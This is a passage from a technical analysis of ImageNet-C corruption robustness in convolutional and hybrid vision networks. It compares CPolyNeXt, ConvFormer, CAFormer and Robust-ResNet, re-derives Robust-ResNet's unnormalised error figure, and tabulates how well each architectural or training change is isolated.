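Wang and colleagues replaced activation functions with products of features in a set of convolutional networks. The largest, CPolyNeXt-L, has 57 million parameters and an mCE of 42.5. CAFormer-B36 has an mCE of 42.6 with 99 million parameters. ConvFormer-M36 is a better comparison for judging the effect of removing activation functions, because it is also convolutional and has 57 million parameters. Its mCE is 46.5, which is 4.0 points higher than CPolyNeXt-L's, but the two networks also differ in many other ways.

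| | ConvFormer-M36 | CPolyNeXt-L |
|---|---|---|
| Channels per stage | 96, 192, 384, 576 | 96, 192, 384, 576 |
| Pairs of mixer and channel MLP | 36 | 96 |
| Depthwise filters | One, 7 × 7 | Three: a spread-out 5 × 5 and two 3 × 3 |
| Longer skip connections | None | From the two preceding groups of blocks |
| Batch size | 4,096 | 1,024 |
| Weight decay | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Averaging of the weights | None | Last 200 epochs |
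| Peak stochastic depth rate | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Dropout by the end of training | 0 | 0.6 |

Both networks train for 300 epochs, so the smaller batch gives CPolyNeXt-L four times as many weight updates. CPolyNeXt-L also multiplies the output of every mixer and MLP by a trained factor between 0 and 1, which keeps the products from growing too large.

Ablations on the smallest CPolyNeXt suggest that several of these changes matter as much as the missing activation functions. They measured only clean accuracy, which is 80.2% for the intact network. Restoring an ordinary MLP with GELU lowers it by 0.1 to 0.4 points, and restoring an ordinary separable convolution with GELU lowers it by 0.9. Removing the longer skip connections lowers it by 0.6, and using a third as many blocks per group, each wider, lowers it by 1.5. The team's regularisation settings alone raised ConvFormer-S18's clean accuracy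 by only 0.1 points.

Another result hints that multiplying features may help with corruption in particular. MONet-S, an earlier network without activation functions, has an mCE of 49.7 and a clean accuracy of 81.3%. ConvFormer-S18 is 1.7 points more accurate on clean images but has a higher mCE of 51.7. However, CPolyNeXt took its weight averaging from MONet, so the two families share part of their training as well as the multiplication of features.

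Yu and colleagues retrained ConvFormer-S18, changing only the activation to the simpler ReLU, and clean accuracy fell from 83.0% to 82.1%. They did not publish that model's mCE, which would give a cleaner test of how much the activation changes corruption error.

### Robust-ResNet and its 34.9

The robustness table of Yu and colleagues lists a convolutional network, Robust-ResNet, with an mCE of 34.9 at 81.6% clean accuracy. Among the models without extra training data, the next lowest mCE at 224 pixels is CAFormer's 42.6. Judging by the Robust-ResNet entry, the choice of mixer seems almost irrelevant.

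The number is almost certainly not an mCE in the usual sense, and appears to be an average error rate that was not divided by AlexNet's. It comes from *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2022), which is by a different team from the one behind CPolyNeXt. The paper's ImageNet-C column lists 42.8 for DeiT-S and 37.9 for DeiT-B, whereas Tian and colleagues measured mCEs of 54.60 and 48.52 for those networks. Zhou and colleagues report that DeiT-S and DeiT-B classify 58.1% and 62.7% of corrupted images correctly, which means error rates of 41.9% and 37.3%, within a point of the figures in the column.

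For both DeiT models, mCE is 1.28 times the figure in that column. Multiplying 34.9 by the same factor gives an mCE of about 44.6, which puts Robust-ResNet between ConvFormer-M36 at 46.5 and CAFormer-M36 at 42.6. That is still a remarkable result for a network without attention that is 2.9 points less accurate than ConvFormer-M36 on clean images, though Robust-ResNet uses about a third more computation. The 34.9 figure is not in the paper's table of large models, where the three best networks have errors of 35.1 to 35.6, so it may come from another version.

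Wang, Bai and colleagues built this design by borrowing transformer features other than attention. They started from four versions of a ResNet with 3 × 3 depthwise filters, trained them with DeiT's 300-epoch recipe, and kept computation close to that of DeiT-S. They then changed the first layer to cut the image into separate squares of 16 × 16 pixels, enlarged the depthwise filters to 11 × 11 (7 × 7 in one version), and kept one activation function and one normalisation layer in each block instead of three of each. The table gives average error on ImageNet-C in per cent, not divided by AlexNet's error.

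| Block | Starting point | 16-pixel squares | Squares and larger filters | All three changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck | 50.1 | 44.3 | 42.5 | 42.3 |
| Inverted bottleneck | 47.7 | 42.5 | 41.1 | 42.1 |
| Inverted, filter moved up | 47.9 | 43.9 | 43.7 | 40.9 |
| Inverted, filter moved down | 49.0 | 43.8 | 43.7 | 41.6 |

All four finished networks have a lower error than DeiT-S at 42.8. Changing the first layer reduces error most, by 4.0 to 5.8 points, or roughly 5 to 7 points of mCE. Clean accuracy falls by 1.2 to 2.1 points with this change, so the gain cannot come from a generally better network. Larger filters, which belong to the mixer, reduce error by only another 0.1 to 1.8 points. Also removing activation and normalisation layers helps three versions and raises the error of the fourth by a point.

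The new first layer also shrinks the grid to 14 × 14 in one step, so the first three stages all work at that resolution, and the team added blocks to the third stage to keep computation constant. The coarser grid is probably not the main reason for the gain, because four overlapping 3 × 3 convolutions shrink the image by the same factor, and with them the error changed by between −1.7 and +0.5 points. Squares of 4 × 4 pixels, the size that ConvNeXt uses, did not help either, and error rose by about a point in three of the four versions. Tian and colleagues credited overlapping patches with part of PVTv2's advantage over PVTv1, so overlap does not have the same effect in every design.

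For the large models, the team increased the width, added more than 20 blocks and switched to ConvNeXt-B's training recipe. Three of the four then had corruption errors 2.3 to 2.8 points below DeiT-B's 37.9, but DeiT-B was not trained with that recipe, so the comparisons at the smaller size are better controlled. The team repeated its experiments with three random seeds and found only small variations.

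Their results are also relevant to the doubtful ResNet-50 figure from Zhou and colleagues. Their own ResNet-50, trained with DeiT's recipe, classifies 48.8% of corrupted images correctly, which is closer to 50.6% than to 43.9%. The recipe therefore probably accounts for more of the ResNet-50's improvement than the step-by-step table suggests, and squeeze-and-excitation for less.

### The effects side by side

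The next table lists each change with the fall in mCE that goes with it. The figures come from models trained only on ImageNet-1K unless the row mentions pre-training, and the Robust-ResNet rows use the factor of 1.28. The last column gives a grade for how well each comparison isolates the change.

| Change | Fall in mCE | What else changes | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention for convolution in the last two stages (ConvFormer to CAFormer) | 2.4 to 4.3 | Optimiser, one regularisation setting | Good |
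| Twice the depth, S18 to S36 | 4.6 (ConvFormer), 2.7 (CAFormer) | Stochastic depth; head dropout in CAFormer | Good |
| Full range of size, S18 to B36 | 5.4 (ConvFormer), 4.8 (CAFormer) | Regularisation | Good |
| Full range of size with pre-training | 12.5 (ConvFormer), 13.0 (CAFormer) | Regularisation | Good |
| ImageNet-21K pre-training at S18 | 4.2 (ConvFormer), 2.6 (CAFormer) | Length of training, fine-tuning | Moderate |
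| ImageNet-21K pre-training at B36 | 11.3 (ConvFormer), 10.8 (CAFormer) | Length of training, fine-tuning | Moderate |
| DeiT's training recipe for ViT-S | 6.4 | Nothing in the architecture | Good |
| Efficient channel attention for the MLP in ViT-S | 8.5 | Size, possibly a convolution in the MLP | Moderate |
| FAN design added to Swin-T | 5.1 | Possibly size and a convolution in the MLP | Moderate |
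| 16-pixel squares in the first layer of a ResNet | About 5 to 7 | Grid in the early stages, number of blocks | Good |
| All three Robust-ResNet changes | About 7 to 10 | Includes larger filters in the mixer | Good for the package |
| ConvNeXt to ConvFormer | 0.3 to 4.1 | Block, first layer, width, size, activation | Weak |
| ConvFormer to CPolyNeXt at similar size | 2.6 to 4.0 | Filters, depth, skip connections, recipe | Weak |
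| Swin-T to CAFormer-S18 | 14.6 | Nearly everything, including the kind of attention | Very weak |
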